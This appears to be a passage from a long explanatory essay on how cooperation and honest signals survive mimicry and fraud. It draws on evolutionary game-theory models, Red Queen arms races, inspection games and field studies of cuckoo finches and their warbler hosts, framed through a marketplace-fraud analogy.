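|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exploiters | 0 | Handshakers, 3% of the population | 0.01 |
| Handshakers | 0.98 | A single mimic | 1.49 |
| Mimics | −0.01 | A single silent exploiter | 0 |

Once only mimics remain, sending the phrase earns nothing, and exploiters who stop sending it do slightly better. The phrase falls out of use and a later group of handshakers can use it again, so the cycle doesn't require an endless supply of new signals. The cycle has an extra stage without cooperation, and if all three stages lasted equally long, cooperation would occur a third of the time. The small cost of sending the phrase also brings back a minimum group size, because handshakers would lose money if they made up less than 2% of the population.

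Wiseman and Yilankaya also simulated the process with mutation rates above zero and found that cooperation could last for long periods. It did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual exploitation and the temptation to exploit a cooperator was small. In some cases, though, a higher temptation increased cooperation. One possible reason is that new handshakers can't spread while mimics still do well by exploiting the old ones. A higher temptation makes the old handshake collapse sooner, so the next one can start sooner. But a faster collapse also shortens the cooperative period, so this explanation works only if the earlier start adds more cooperation than the faster collapse removes.

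### Warning colours

Biologists have known of a similar kind of copying since 1862, when the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described Amazonian butterflies that resemble foul-tasting species. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species copies the warning colours of a harmful one, as many hoverflies copy wasps. Predators that have learned to avoid the harmful species then avoid the harmless one too.

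The mimics do well only while they are fairly rare. Imagine a bird that gains 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses 4 from biting a wasp. If hoverflies make up a share *m* of the striped insects, attacking one at random pays when

$$m > 4(1-m),$$

that is, when more than 80% of them are hoverflies. Below that share the stripes protect both species. Above it the bird should attack anything striped, which is bad for the hoverflies and also for the wasps, whose warning no longer works. If a sting cost the bird only 1, the stripes would lose their effect once half the insects were hoverflies. A more dangerous model can therefore support more mimics.

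In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators learn from experience and become warier as mimics spread. The basic handshake model lacks this frequency dependence.

Honest traders are probably more like the birds. Suppose a trader can deal with a partner who shows the badge or walk away and earn 0. The trader gains 1 if the partner is honest and loses 0.5 if the badge is forged, so dealing is better than walking away as long as fewer than two thirds of the badges are forged. Above that share, honest traders ignore the badge and forgers gain nothing from it.

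Honest signallers in nature have a harder time changing their signal, however. A wasp with a new pattern would have to rely on birds that have never learned to avoid it, and the first wasps to carry it might die teaching them. A new handshake needs to mean something only to the few who use it. (Cuckoo eggs that resemble the host's own are a further case of mimicry, in which the host does the learning.)

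### One signal or a hundred

If the cycle keeps cooperation alive, a population that has only one signal and no way to retire or replace it should lose cooperation for good. Song, Shen and Han (2025) studied such a case in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*. In their model, players can say that they intend to cooperate or stay silent, and sending the signal doesn't reduce their payoff. There are four strategies: cooperators who trust everyone, cooperators who cooperate only with those who signal, exploiters who stay silent, and exploiters who mimic the signal. The selective cooperators and the mimics lose some payoff, a "reasoning cost", for thinking about what their partner will do.

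When anyone can meet anyone and players strongly prefer to copy successful strategies, cooperation fails. Without a reasoning cost, mimics take over. With a cost of 0.1, mimics increase at first, but silent exploiters then replace them, as in the last row of the table above. All four strategies last only when success hardly affects whom players copy, and each then makes up about a quarter of the population by chance.

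Cooperation can survive on a grid, where players meet only their neighbours. In one setting, with a reasoning cost between roughly 0.16 and 0.26, the mimics died out and both kinds of cooperator persisted alongside silent exploiters. The temptation to exploit in that setting was 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the donation game used here. A follow-up, *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), criticises the earlier explanation for using only four of eight possible strategies, so the details may well change.

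People in laboratory experiments behave much as the model without neighbours predicts. In the experiments that Song and colleagues review, letting strangers talk before a one-shot game raises cooperation at first, but the effect often fades. It tends to last when the same people play each other repeatedly.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave 1,800 simulated agents a hundred signals instead of one. Each signal had a fixed cost but initially no meaning. Every agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of signals that would make it cooperate. Agents met at random and played a prisoner's dilemma once per generation.

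Cooperation did not die out. Signals that attracted cooperation spread, exploiters copied them, and the population moved on to other signals. But exploitation remained more common than cooperation, and in the most common kind of meeting, one side cooperated and the other exploited it. When the same agents played a stag hunt, in which exploiting a cooperator yields a lower payoff than cooperating with one, cooperation became almost universal and the population settled on a few signals that reduced the sender's payoff little or not at all. This agrees with Robson's argument about games in which faking brings no benefit.

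To find out what sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Abolhasani and colleagues used simplified equations that track only average behaviour. Cooperation collapsed in these equations, but partly recovered when the researchers added a bonus for rare signals to represent the period before exploiters find a new signal. They chose the size of the bonus, and made it fourteen times as large for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma as in the stag hunt. The recovery shows that temporarily protecting new signals from exploiters would be enough to sustain some cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that such protection is the main cause of cooperation in the full simulation.

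In their other tests, cooperation did especially well when signals changed at a moderate rate and the rules for responding to them changed slowly. At these rates, agents kept finding new signals without forgetting which ones to answer with cooperation.

### Mimics that have to behave

A population can also be full of mimics and still cooperate most of the time. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) simulated 100 individuals in three versions of a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, cooperators recognise exploiters without error, refuse to help them and punish them. Nearly everyone in this version is a cooperator and behaves like one.

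The second version adds mimics. Each individual has a mimicry score and a sensitivity score, both between 0 and 1. A mimic cheats if its mimicry score is more than twice its partner's sensitivity score, and otherwise cooperates to avoid punishment. Over 100,000 generations, the median rate of cooperation was 82%, although individuals disposed to exploit generally outnumbered those disposed to cooperate.

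In the third version, some mimics learn to cheat unnoticed and also punish other cheats. The median cooperation rate fell to 60%, and exploiters and mimics came to make up almost the whole population.

Goodman concludes that cooperation may persist because exploiters lack the opportunity to cheat, rather than because people prefer to cooperate. This makes cooperators' share harder to use as a measure of lasting advantage. In the third version, the ability to detect mimics failed completely by that measure, yet it still made most encounters cooperative. The number of honest deals is a better measure for anyone who cares about how a marketplace works.

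Two changes in the third version could explain the fall from 82% to 60%. The covert mimics were undetectable, and they could cheat if their mimicry score was above their partner's sensitivity, where before it had to be twice as high. If both scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a mimic could cheat in a quarter of its meetings under the old rule and in half under the new one. A population made up only of mimics would then cooperate 75% of the time under the old rule and 50% under the new one. Goodman reports that cooperation went from centring above 75% to centring above 50%, so the easier threshold alone might account for much of the fall.

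The payoffs were also small compared with the noise in the model. Mutual cooperation raised an individual's chance of reproducing by 0.1, while a random change of up to 0.4 in either direction followed each round of reproduction. The percentages are best read as an illustration that the share of cooperative acts can differ from the share of cooperators. Evidence about people is less bleak. In the studies Goodman cites, people detect imitations of honest signals, such as laughter or a local accent, about two thirds of the time.

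### Is every signal eventually copied?

Exploiters will copy a signal that cooperators recognise only if they can do so without adopting the behaviour it stands for, and only if copying raises their payoff. The handshake models therefore don't show that exploiters will eventually copy every such signal. In the donation game, a mimic's payoff is 0.5 higher than a handshaker's, so a signal that lowers exploiters' payoffs by over 0.5 more than it lowers cooperators' would keep exploiters out.

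*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) describes a case where exploiters can't copy cooperators' signals. Players usually adopt the most successful strategy in use, sometimes copy someone at random, and very rarely invent a new strategy. If each player can tell with certainty whether a partner follows the same strategy, full cooperation is the long-run outcome. If half the population cooperates only with its own kind and the other half are would-be mimics, the cooperators' average payoff is 0.5 and the mimics' is 0, because exploiting makes the mimics' strategy different, which their partners can detect.

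This depends entirely on identification being certain. When it is imperfect, Levine and Pesendorfer find that the amount of cooperation depends on how reliable identification is, and that universal exploitation returns if the information is poor enough. Heller and Mohlin get a harsher result from a model of deception in which players who aren't being deceived see a partner's type with some probability and otherwise learn nothing. If that probability is even slightly below one, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable state, however large the payoff penalty for deception. For cases without a stable state in their main model, they conjecture that the population cycles endlessly between naive cooperation and periods of deception and inefficiency.

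The two results conflict less than they seem to. Heller and Mohlin ask whether a population can resist every small invasion, while Levine and Pesendorfer ask which state it is in most of the time. A population could cooperate most of the time even if no cooperative state can resist every small invasion. Levine and Pesendorfer's question is more useful for judging a capability.

A population can also escape the cycle if players judge partners by their past actions instead of a signal. In *Observations on Cooperation*, players can look up a few of a partner's past actions. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can then last if a player gains more by exploiting an exploiter than by exploiting a cooperator. Players cooperate with partners whose sampled actions include no exploitative acts, sometimes exploit those with one, and exploit those with two or more.

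Exploiting someone damages a player's own record equally whoever the victim is, so players should exploit the partners they gain most from. If cooperators are the most profitable victims, players have reason to cheat partners with good records and spare those with bad ones, which rewards bad behaviour.

Where the condition holds, the handshake helps the population reach this state. Handshakers first displace the exploiters. Agents who send the phrase but check records instead of looking for it then displace the handshakers, who lose some payoff by looking. Finally, agents who check records and send nothing take over. Mimics could copy the phrase, but by then nobody relies on it. The handshake's temporary advantage therefore has a permanent effect, a possibility that a test at launch and a test of the signal's final value would both miss.

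The donation game lies on the borderline, since exploiting gains 0.5 against either kind of partner. Experiments at or near this borderline, which Heller and Mohlin summarise, typically found 50% to 75% cooperation when people could see three to six of a partner's past actions. In the one experiment they know of where exploiting gained more against cooperators, cooperation was only 30% to 50%, even though people saw ten past actions. Records of behaviour seem to help, but one experiment is weak support for the theory's dividing line. The model also assumes that the records are genuine, whereas a fraudster can buy an old account and present someone else's record as their own.

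Exploiters therefore won't necessarily copy every signal eventually. It is reasonable to expect them to copy signals that are easy to produce, that they can observe, and that they would profit from using, which describes most badges and phrases. Even then, the copying could take anywhere from a week to a century.

### What a cycle is worth

Suppose a new badge protects honest trade for twelve months before forgeries ruin it, and the marketplace then needs twelve months to establish another. Honest trade flourishes half the time, and no single badge changes that fraction in the long run. If honest traders could replace a ruined badge in three months, honest trade would flourish for twelve of every fifteen months, or 80% of the time. This gain would last through any number of forgeries, provided the forgers didn't get faster too. If they learned to copy each new badge within three months, the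 figure would fall back to 50%, with each cycle taking six months instead of the original twenty-four.

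## How fast each side adapts: Red Queen dynamics

If forgers and honest traders speed up equally, badges come and go more quickly but neither side gains. Biologists call this a Red Queen race, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

### Van Valen's hypothesis

The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, Van Valen used data on how long 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted. The risk of extinction did not fall with age, even though older groups had had longer to adapt. If 5% of the genera in a larger group disappear in one million years, about 5% of the survivors disappear in the next million, however old they are.

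Van Valen looked for the cause in interactions between species, as Solé (2022) explains in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*. When one species improves, its competitors, predators or prey do worse until they improve too, so all of them keep adapting without becoming any safer. Fossils alone don't establish this, since climate changes that hit old and new groups alike would also produce a constant extinction risk. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) critically re-examined the hypothesis and explained that it requires every species in a community to adapt continuously, which stops any one of them from gaining a long-term advantage.

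Van Valen's Red Queen argument assumes that one species' gain is always another's loss. That assumption doesn't hold in the donation game, so the argument doesn't settle in general whether cooperators can keep an advantage. In the worked example based on McNally and Jackson's model, better detection nearly doubled cooperators' payoffs without increasing their lead over deceivers.

### Escalation, cycles and rest points

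Biologists later used the name "Red Queen" for arms races between particular opponents, such as hosts and parasites. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) apply it both to races that push a trait in one direction and to races that favour first one variant and then another. They find natural examples of each and suggest that several kinds often occur at the same time.

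To judge a capability, it helps to know which of three courses the race is taking. In an escalation, both sides keep improving and the exploiters' success rate stays the same. For example, a detector checks ten signs instead of two, and fraudsters learn to fake all ten. In a cycle, each side returns to methods it has used before, such as an old handshake that can be used again because it fell out of use. The race can also settle at a rest point, where a further step would take either side more effort than it is worth. The deceivers in the earlier example stopped there if a better disguise would have taken too much effort.

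A marketplace could tell escalation, cycling and a rest point apart by running today's fraud detector on last year's fraudsters. If the two sides have been escalating, the detector would catch nearly all of them. If they are cycling, it might catch a smaller share of last year's fraudsters than of today's, because it no longer checks for last year's trick. If they are at a rest point, it would catch about the same share of both.

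Tests against an opponent that never changes can also give a wrong idea of how fast attackers adapt. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment by Paterson and colleagues with bacteria and a virus that infects them. In one treatment, the researchers kept supplying the virus with fresh bacteria of the original type. In the other, both could evolve, and the rate of molecular evolution was significantly higher. This doesn't prove that the virus became better at infecting, but it suggests that attackers adapt more slowly in a test with a fixed defence than they would in practice.

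### What makes one side faster

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, used a simple model to separate the factors that affect how fast each side adapts. In marketplace terms, fraudsters use one of two tricks, and honest traders look for one of the two. If the traders look for the trick in use, they earn 1 and the fraudsters earn 0. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. Whichever side is behind gains by switching, so the population cycles through the strategies.

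One side can adapt faster than the other because its generations are shorter, it tries new variants more often, it has more members, or payoffs have a stronger effect on which of its members reproduce. In the long run, each of these differences helped the faster side. But trying new variants more often made no difference over the first 50 generations, so a short trial would miss its benefit.

When new variants are rare, Veller and colleagues' results give a formula for how much inventiveness is worth. Let both sides have $N$ members and the same strength of selection $w$, and let new variants arrive $r$ times as fast on the first side. Then

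$$\frac{\text{time ahead}}{\text{time behind}} = \frac{1+\rho r}{r+\rho}, \qquad \rho = (1+w)^{N-1}.$$

With 50 members and $w$ = 0.05, $\rho$ is about 10.9, and fraudsters who try new tricks three times as often as traders try new checks are ahead about 71% of the time. With very strong selection, the figure approaches 75%. With no selection, it is 50%, because new tricks that work spread no more readily than those that fail.

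The formula leaves out how hard it is for each side to change. A forger can reword a message in minutes, while a marketplace that replaces its badge has to inform every trader. In computer security, the resources needed to train a new attacker slow the exploiters instead.

### Life and dinner

In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed the *life-dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Rabbits are therefore under stronger selection to run fast, which helps keep them ahead.

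With fraud, the principle seems to favour exploiters. In the donation game, a cooperator who fails to spot an exploiter loses 0.5, whereas an exploiter who fails to fool a cooperator misses out on 1.5. The stakes also depend on how often the two meet. If 90% of traders are honest and detection goes from absent to perfect, an honest trader gains an average of 0.05 per round and a fraudster loses 1.35, 27 times as much. The stakes are equal only when honest traders make up a quarter of the population. So as cooperators become more common, each of them gains less from staying alert, and each remaining exploiter gains more from a better trick.

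Pooling makes the contest less lopsided. Among 1,000 traders, the 900 honest ones have a combined stake of 45 and the 100 fraudsters a combined stake of 135, and this three-to-one ratio holds for any mix of the two groups. An operator that builds one detector for everybody can act on the honest traders' combined stake, while fraudsters who hide their tricks from one another each act only on their own stake. There are also fewer fraudsters to think of new tricks.

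The principle can also reverse, because exploiters do not always have more to lose, even if they live by exploiting. A fraud that empties someone's savings account threatens the victim's livelihood, while a fraudster who fails can try the next person. Fraudsters with other good ways to earn a living also have less at stake than their income from fraud suggests.

### When the slower side gains

In mutualisms, where both species benefit from the relationship, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get more than its share of the benefits, which they called the *Red King effect*.

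Their model resembles a bargain between two populations. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 1.5 each | Player 1, partner 2 |
| **Player insists** | Player 2, partner 1 | 0 each |

Insisting pays better than yielding only if fewer than a third of possible partners insist. If half of each population insists at the start, yielding pays better on both sides, and the faster-evolving population shifts towards it more quickly. Once fewer than a third of that population insists, insisting pays better for the slower population, many of whose members still insist. The slower side ends up with a payoff of 2 and the faster side with 1. In another account of the work, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution limits a species' ability to change its behaviour, which lets it commit to a threat.

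The effect depends on the payoffs. In this example, a population that hardly changes while the other adapts wins from two thirds of all possible starting mixtures. If two yielding partners earned only 0.5 each, the slower population would win from 40%, because both populations would move towards insisting from many more of the starting mixtures, and the faster one would get there first. The effect also depends on the number of players. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) showed in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that faster evolution can be favourable in groups even where slower evolution is favourable in pairs.

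Which population does better also depends on when one looks. With the payoffs in the table, Veller and colleagues found that the population under weaker selection did better at first but worse in the long run, after rare mutations had moved the populations back and forth between the two bargains many times. In large populations under strong selection, however, those moves take so long that Veller and colleagues consider the long-run result irrelevant in practice. The outcome that matters in that case is the first bargain the populations reach.

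*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) links the effect to stakes. In its model of co-authorship, junior researchers have less at stake and change their behaviour more slowly. They therefore hold on longer to their preferred norm, which takes account of each author's contribution, and eventually pull the field towards it. Having less at stake helps them in this model, whereas it is a disadvantage under the life-dinner principle.

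This affects how cooperators divide what they produce, but it doesn't directly help them against fraudsters, because an honest trader would rather not trade than reach any bargain with a fraudster. In *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, Frean and Abraham (2004) model a host and the microbes inside it as players in a prisoner's dilemma where each can cooperate to any degree. If the microbes adapt much faster, the host does best as a "miser", giving back just enough to make full cooperation worthwhile for them. With a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, the host gives slightly over a third of full cooperation. Its payoff is then about 1.33 and the microbes' is barely more than 0, whereas full cooperation by both would give each 1.

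In Frean and Abraham's simulations, the microbes' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. This happened only when hosts responded to each microbe individually and the microbes could not leave, so sellers who can move to another marketplace should get a better deal than the microbes did.

Evidence from nature is harder to interpret. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* reports faster molecular evolution in ants that partner with plants, although the Red King effect might suggest slow evolution. But these rates don't show which partner gets the larger share of the benefits.

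### Defenders who relax

Cooperators can also lose an advantage even when exploiters don't improve, if cooperators take less care once they are safer. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime as an *inspection game*, in which a citizen decides whether to offend and the police decide whether to check.

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) set the gain from offending at 5. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and earns a reward of 10 if it uncovers an offence. The fine is either 6 or 25.

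If a share $o$ of citizens offend, an inspection earns $10o - 5$ on average. Inspectors should check everyone if more than half of citizens offend, and nobody if fewer than half do. If inspectors check a share $i$ of citizens, offending earns $5 - 6i$ under the low fine, so everyone should offend when $i$ is below 5/6 and nobody should when it is above. The only Nash equilibrium is the point where both sides are indifferent:

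| Fine | Rate of inspection | Rate of offending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 = 83% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 25 | 5/25 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |

The higher fine makes inspection rarer and leaves offending where it was. In general, inspection equals the gain from offending divided by the fine, and offending equals the cost of an inspection divided by its reward. Each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour, as Rauhut (2015) explains in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*

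At first, though, the higher fine works well. With inspection still at 83%, offending loses almost 16 on average, so people stop. Inspectors then find few offences and check less, and offending becomes attractive again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies replicator dynamics to the two populations and finds stable oscillations. These oscillations don't make the fine more effective on average, because payoff gaps again average zero over a full cycle and the average rates therefore equal those in the table. The same paper reports that the paradox no longer holds in simulations of finite populations.

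In this model, cutting the cost of an inspection from 5 to 2 would lower offending to 20%, and it would stay there on average. A marketplace might therefore reduce fraud more durably with a cheap check than with a harsh penalty.

This conclusion assumes that both sides respond accurately to each other's payoffs, that neither can commit first, and that the inspector's reward does not depend on the fine. If the reward rose to 25 along with the fine, offending would fall to 20%. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) replied in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They argued that even with simultaneous moves, it holds only when the available policies are discrete and the changes in payoff are small enough.

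The first of these points matters most for cooperators. Suppose inspectors publicly bind themselves to checking 21% of citizens. If the fine is 25, an offender loses 0.25 on average, so nobody offends. If the fine were 6, the inspectors would have to check more than 83% of citizens, so the higher fine makes deterrence much easier. But when nobody offends, the inspectors lose 5 on every check and find nothing, so here too it helps if they can't adapt quickly and stop checking.

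Rauhut and Junker tested the game with 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Participants could steal money from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. Everyone played 15 rounds with the low fine and 15 with the high one, and half the sessions reversed the order. The high fine reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft. People inspected more and stole less than predicted under the high fine, and did the opposite under the low one.

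Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people are not fully rational. Punishment could also work temporarily because people adapt slowly. Participants saw only the decisions of the people they met, and 15 rounds may not have been enough for inspectors to relax fully. The experiment is good evidence that higher fines reduce offending at first, but weaker evidence about their long-term effect.

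### Do gains on both sides cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that gains in coercive skill cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They base the first claim on a comparison with chess, where two players who train together stay about equally matched, and they think it is strongest for coercion that merely transfers wealth. They say destructive abilities often cancel out too, because each side deters the other, as with nuclear weapons.

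A simple contest model shows when this is right. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined effort. Each does best by spending 0.25 on effort, which leaves it 0.25 on average. If both get a free tool that doubles the effect of their effort, their spending, chances of winning and average payoffs stay the same, so the gains cancel.

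If only one rival has the tool, that rival wins two thirds of the time. Both now spend about 0.22, which leaves the owner with 0.44 on average and the other with 0.11. If the other rival gets the tool later, it still doesn't recover what it lost in the meantime. So when the two sides adapt at different speeds, the argument fails for as long as one side is behind, and permanently if that side never catches up.

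Even when both sides adapt equally fast, the cost of a tool leaves them worse off. Suppose the tool costs 0.05. Each rival is better off buying it whether or not the other does, so both buy it. Their gains in skill cancel out, and each ends up with 0.20 instead of 0.25 because of the money spent on the tool.

For fraud, the argument holds if detection and disguise improve in the same proportion and at no cost, since cooperators' share in the earlier example depended on the ratio of the two. The life-dinner calculation gives some reason to expect that individual fraudsters will work harder on disguise than individual honest traders will on detection. Deterrence helps little here, because victims cannot retaliate against a fraudster with a disposable account.

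Cooperative gains also probably don't always add up when everyone becomes more capable. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated populations of 50 individuals that played repeated games. A small neural network set each individual's probability of cooperating, based on the payoffs of earlier rounds. Mutations added or removed neurons, and having more neurons lowered fitness. Their prisoner's dilemma amounts to a donation game in which a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 5, with 2 added to every payoff.

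Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level, because cooperating with only some partners was then advantageous. Complex strategies in turn favoured other complex strategies that could beat them. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (rank correlation −0.23), though their level of cooperation varied more and reached higher peaks. In a second game, in which cooperators keep part of the benefit they create, the correlation was positive but almost zero.

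Relaxed defences were part of the reason. Once careful cooperators had made cooperation common, individuals who cooperated with everyone could spread, and defectors then invaded. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, since cooperation also influenced which networks survived. But it counts against the idea that a general rise in ability will increase cooperation without changing exploitation.

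## Brood parasites and their hosts

Birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests show how exploiters adapt in nature, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides what exploiters can copy and how quickly they learn. Some of these birds' arms races with their hosts have lasted millions of years. Eggshells also keep well, so biologists can compare parasite and host eggs from different decades.

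About a hundred bird species reproduce only by laying their eggs in other birds' nests (Yang and Zhang, 2024, *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*). These species are called *brood parasites*, and the birds that raise their young are called *hosts*. The common cuckoo of Europe and Asia is the best known brood parasite, but much of the most useful evidence comes from the cuckoo finch, a small African bird. A female cuckoo finch removes host eggs when she lays her own, and the host's chicks usually starve because her chick outcompetes them for food.

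At first, the parasite's eggs usually look nothing like the host's. Hosts that throw out odd eggs raise more young, so rejection spreads. Parasites whose eggs resemble the host's then do better than other parasites, so the mimicry improves. Hosts can respond by noticing smaller differences. Their eggs can also become more varied, so that each female's eggs look alike but differ from her neighbours'.

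Common cuckoos have evolved eggs that mimic those of many of their hosts. Different female lineages specialise in different host species, and the lineages whose hosts reject more eggs lay closer matches. But the match isn't always specific to one host. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports that the eggs of two warbler species that breed side by side formed separate clusters in appearance, while the cuckoo eggs ranged across both clusters and the gap between them.

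Eggs vary from one host female to another, so a forged egg that fools one female fails with most of the others. A secret handshake or a seller's badge lacks this protection because all cooperators share it, and one good forgery works on everyone. The protection from varied eggs is frequency dependent. A female with a rare type of egg is safe only until her type becomes common enough for parasites that match it to spread.

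### Finer discrimination or more varied eggs

*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compares the two defences in three small warblers that nest in the same Zambian grassland. Cuckoo finches regularly parasitise two of them, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola. The third, the rattling cisticola, is also common at the site, but its 211 breeding records there, the oldest from 1969, include no parasitised nests.

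In each trial, the researchers replaced one of a female's eggs with an egg of the same species from another nest, and counted it as accepted if it was still there after three days. They combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern, based on how birds see, into a single distance between any two eggs. The average distance between different females' eggs measures how varied a species' eggs are. They measured discrimination as the distance below which the most similar quarter of rejected eggs fell, so a lower number means that the host notices smaller differences.

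| Host | Trials | Foreign eggs rejected | Variety of eggs | Difference needed for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 125 | 50% | 0.651 | 0.467 |
| Rattling cisticola | 37 | 62% | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Red-faced cisticola | 59 | 56% | 0.381 | 0.283 |

The host species with the most varied eggs was the worst at telling foreign eggs from its own, and the species with the least varied eggs was the best. Spottiswoode and Stevens then simulated cuckoo finches that laid at random in the nests of their usual host. They estimated that prinias would reject 49% of real cuckoo finch eggs and red-faced cisticolas 52%, and therefore concluded that neither varied eggs nor fine discrimination is the better defence.

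One weakness of the measure of discrimination is that where all females lay similar eggs, an egg from another nest can't differ much from the host's own, so the rejected eggs will also differ less. In all three species, the difference needed for rejection is between 72% and 81% of the average difference between eggs, which is roughly what we would expect if it reflected only how much the available eggs differed. Spottiswoode and Stevens argue that they avoided this bias by choosing closely matched eggs. The simulation is better evidence for finer discrimination, because red-faced cisticolas rejected as many forgeries as prinias did even though they faced closer matches. But it used only seven cuckoo finch eggs from red-faced cisticola nests.

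Rejection rates also leave out the hosts' own eggs that they throw out by mistake. A host that reacts to smaller differences will normally make more of these mistakes. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted both errors, accepting a parasite's egg and rejecting the host's own, in 355 trials with four host species of the cuckoo finch. One of these species, the zitting cisticola, did better on both.

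Zitting cisticola eggs come in six distinct types, which differ in background colour and in the size and darkness of the markings. In 90 trials, Dixit and colleagues found that zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. If hosts accept only eggs of their own type, the $n$ types are equally common, and parasites lay at random, then a host accepts a parasitic egg with probability $1/n$, or about 17% for six types. Dixit and colleagues estimated that zitting cisticolas accept 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35% for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. A female cisticola's own eggs are all of one type, so she rarely rejects them; this happened once in the 90 trials.

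The estimate for prinias implies that they reject 65% of forgeries, well above the 49% in the 2011 study. The two studies used different trial eggs and statistical models, so the similar rejection rates that the earlier study found for prinias and red-faced cisticolas may not be exact.

Zitting cisticolas could lose their advantage even if the parasite doesn't improve. If forged eggs also come in distinct types, no forgery will closely match the eggs of a female whose eggs fall between two types. Selection could then favour in-between eggs until the types blur together and the simple rule stops working. Dixit and colleagues raise this possibility but don't know whether it will happen. A defence can benefit every host in a population even though individual hosts do better by departing from it.

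### Prinias and cuckoo finches over fifty years

The test of today's detector on last year's fraudsters has a counterpart in biology. Researchers revived dormant water fleas and their parasites from layers of lake sediment, and found that the parasites were best at infecting water fleas from their own period. Cuckoo finches can't be revived this way, so Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared eggs that a collector gathered in Zambia, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, with eggs from 2007 to 2009.

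Cuckoo finch and prinia eggs had both become more diverse in colour, and cuckoo finch eggs matched the colours of prinia eggs from their own period better than those from the other period. This suggests that the parasites were tracking changes in the hosts' eggs. If they had simply been getting better at mimicry, recent cuckoo finch eggs should have matched old prinia eggs at least as well as old cuckoo finch eggs did.

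*Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) examines the complexity of markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinias reject eggs whose patterns are too simple or too complex compared with their own, and cuckoo finch patterns are on average simpler. Parasites should therefore evolve more complex patterns, and hosts should do the same to stay ahead. Complexity increased by about 0.5% a year, with no significant difference in rate between the two species. The match between their eggs did not detectably improve. Using complexity alone, a statistical classifier correctly identified the species of 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the newer ones.

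They interpret this as a race in which both sides move and neither gains. The data fit that interpretation, which may well be right, but they also fit a race that the hosts are slowly losing on this trait. Their best estimate was that cuckoo finches gained on prinias by 0.4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.9% to a loss of 0.1%. At 0.4% a year, the prinias' lead would have shrunk from 58% in 1970 to about 29% in 2020. Other causes of the change seem less likely. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and a warmer climate should favour fewer markings because dark marks absorb heat.

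The cuckoo finch's genes may limit how fast it adapts to its host, the prinia. The life-dinner principle would otherwise predict that the parasite evolves faster, because every cuckoo finch must fool a host to breed, while up to four in five prinia nests face no attempt at parasitism.

### A limit on forgery

In *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* (2022), Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues analysed DNA from cuckoo finches in the nests of four host species. They found that daughters inherit their eggs' appearance only from their mothers, almost certainly through the W chromosome, which only female birds carry. The lineages that specialise in prinias and in cisticolas separated about 2.3 million years ago, although males and females raised by different hosts still mate freely.

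This kind of inheritance helps a parasite that has several hosts. If egg colour came from both parents, a female raised by prinias might inherit genes for cisticola-like eggs from her father and lay eggs that no host would accept. Common cuckoos that lay blue eggs also inherit the colour from their mothers. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* dates this maternal lineage to about 2.6 million years ago.

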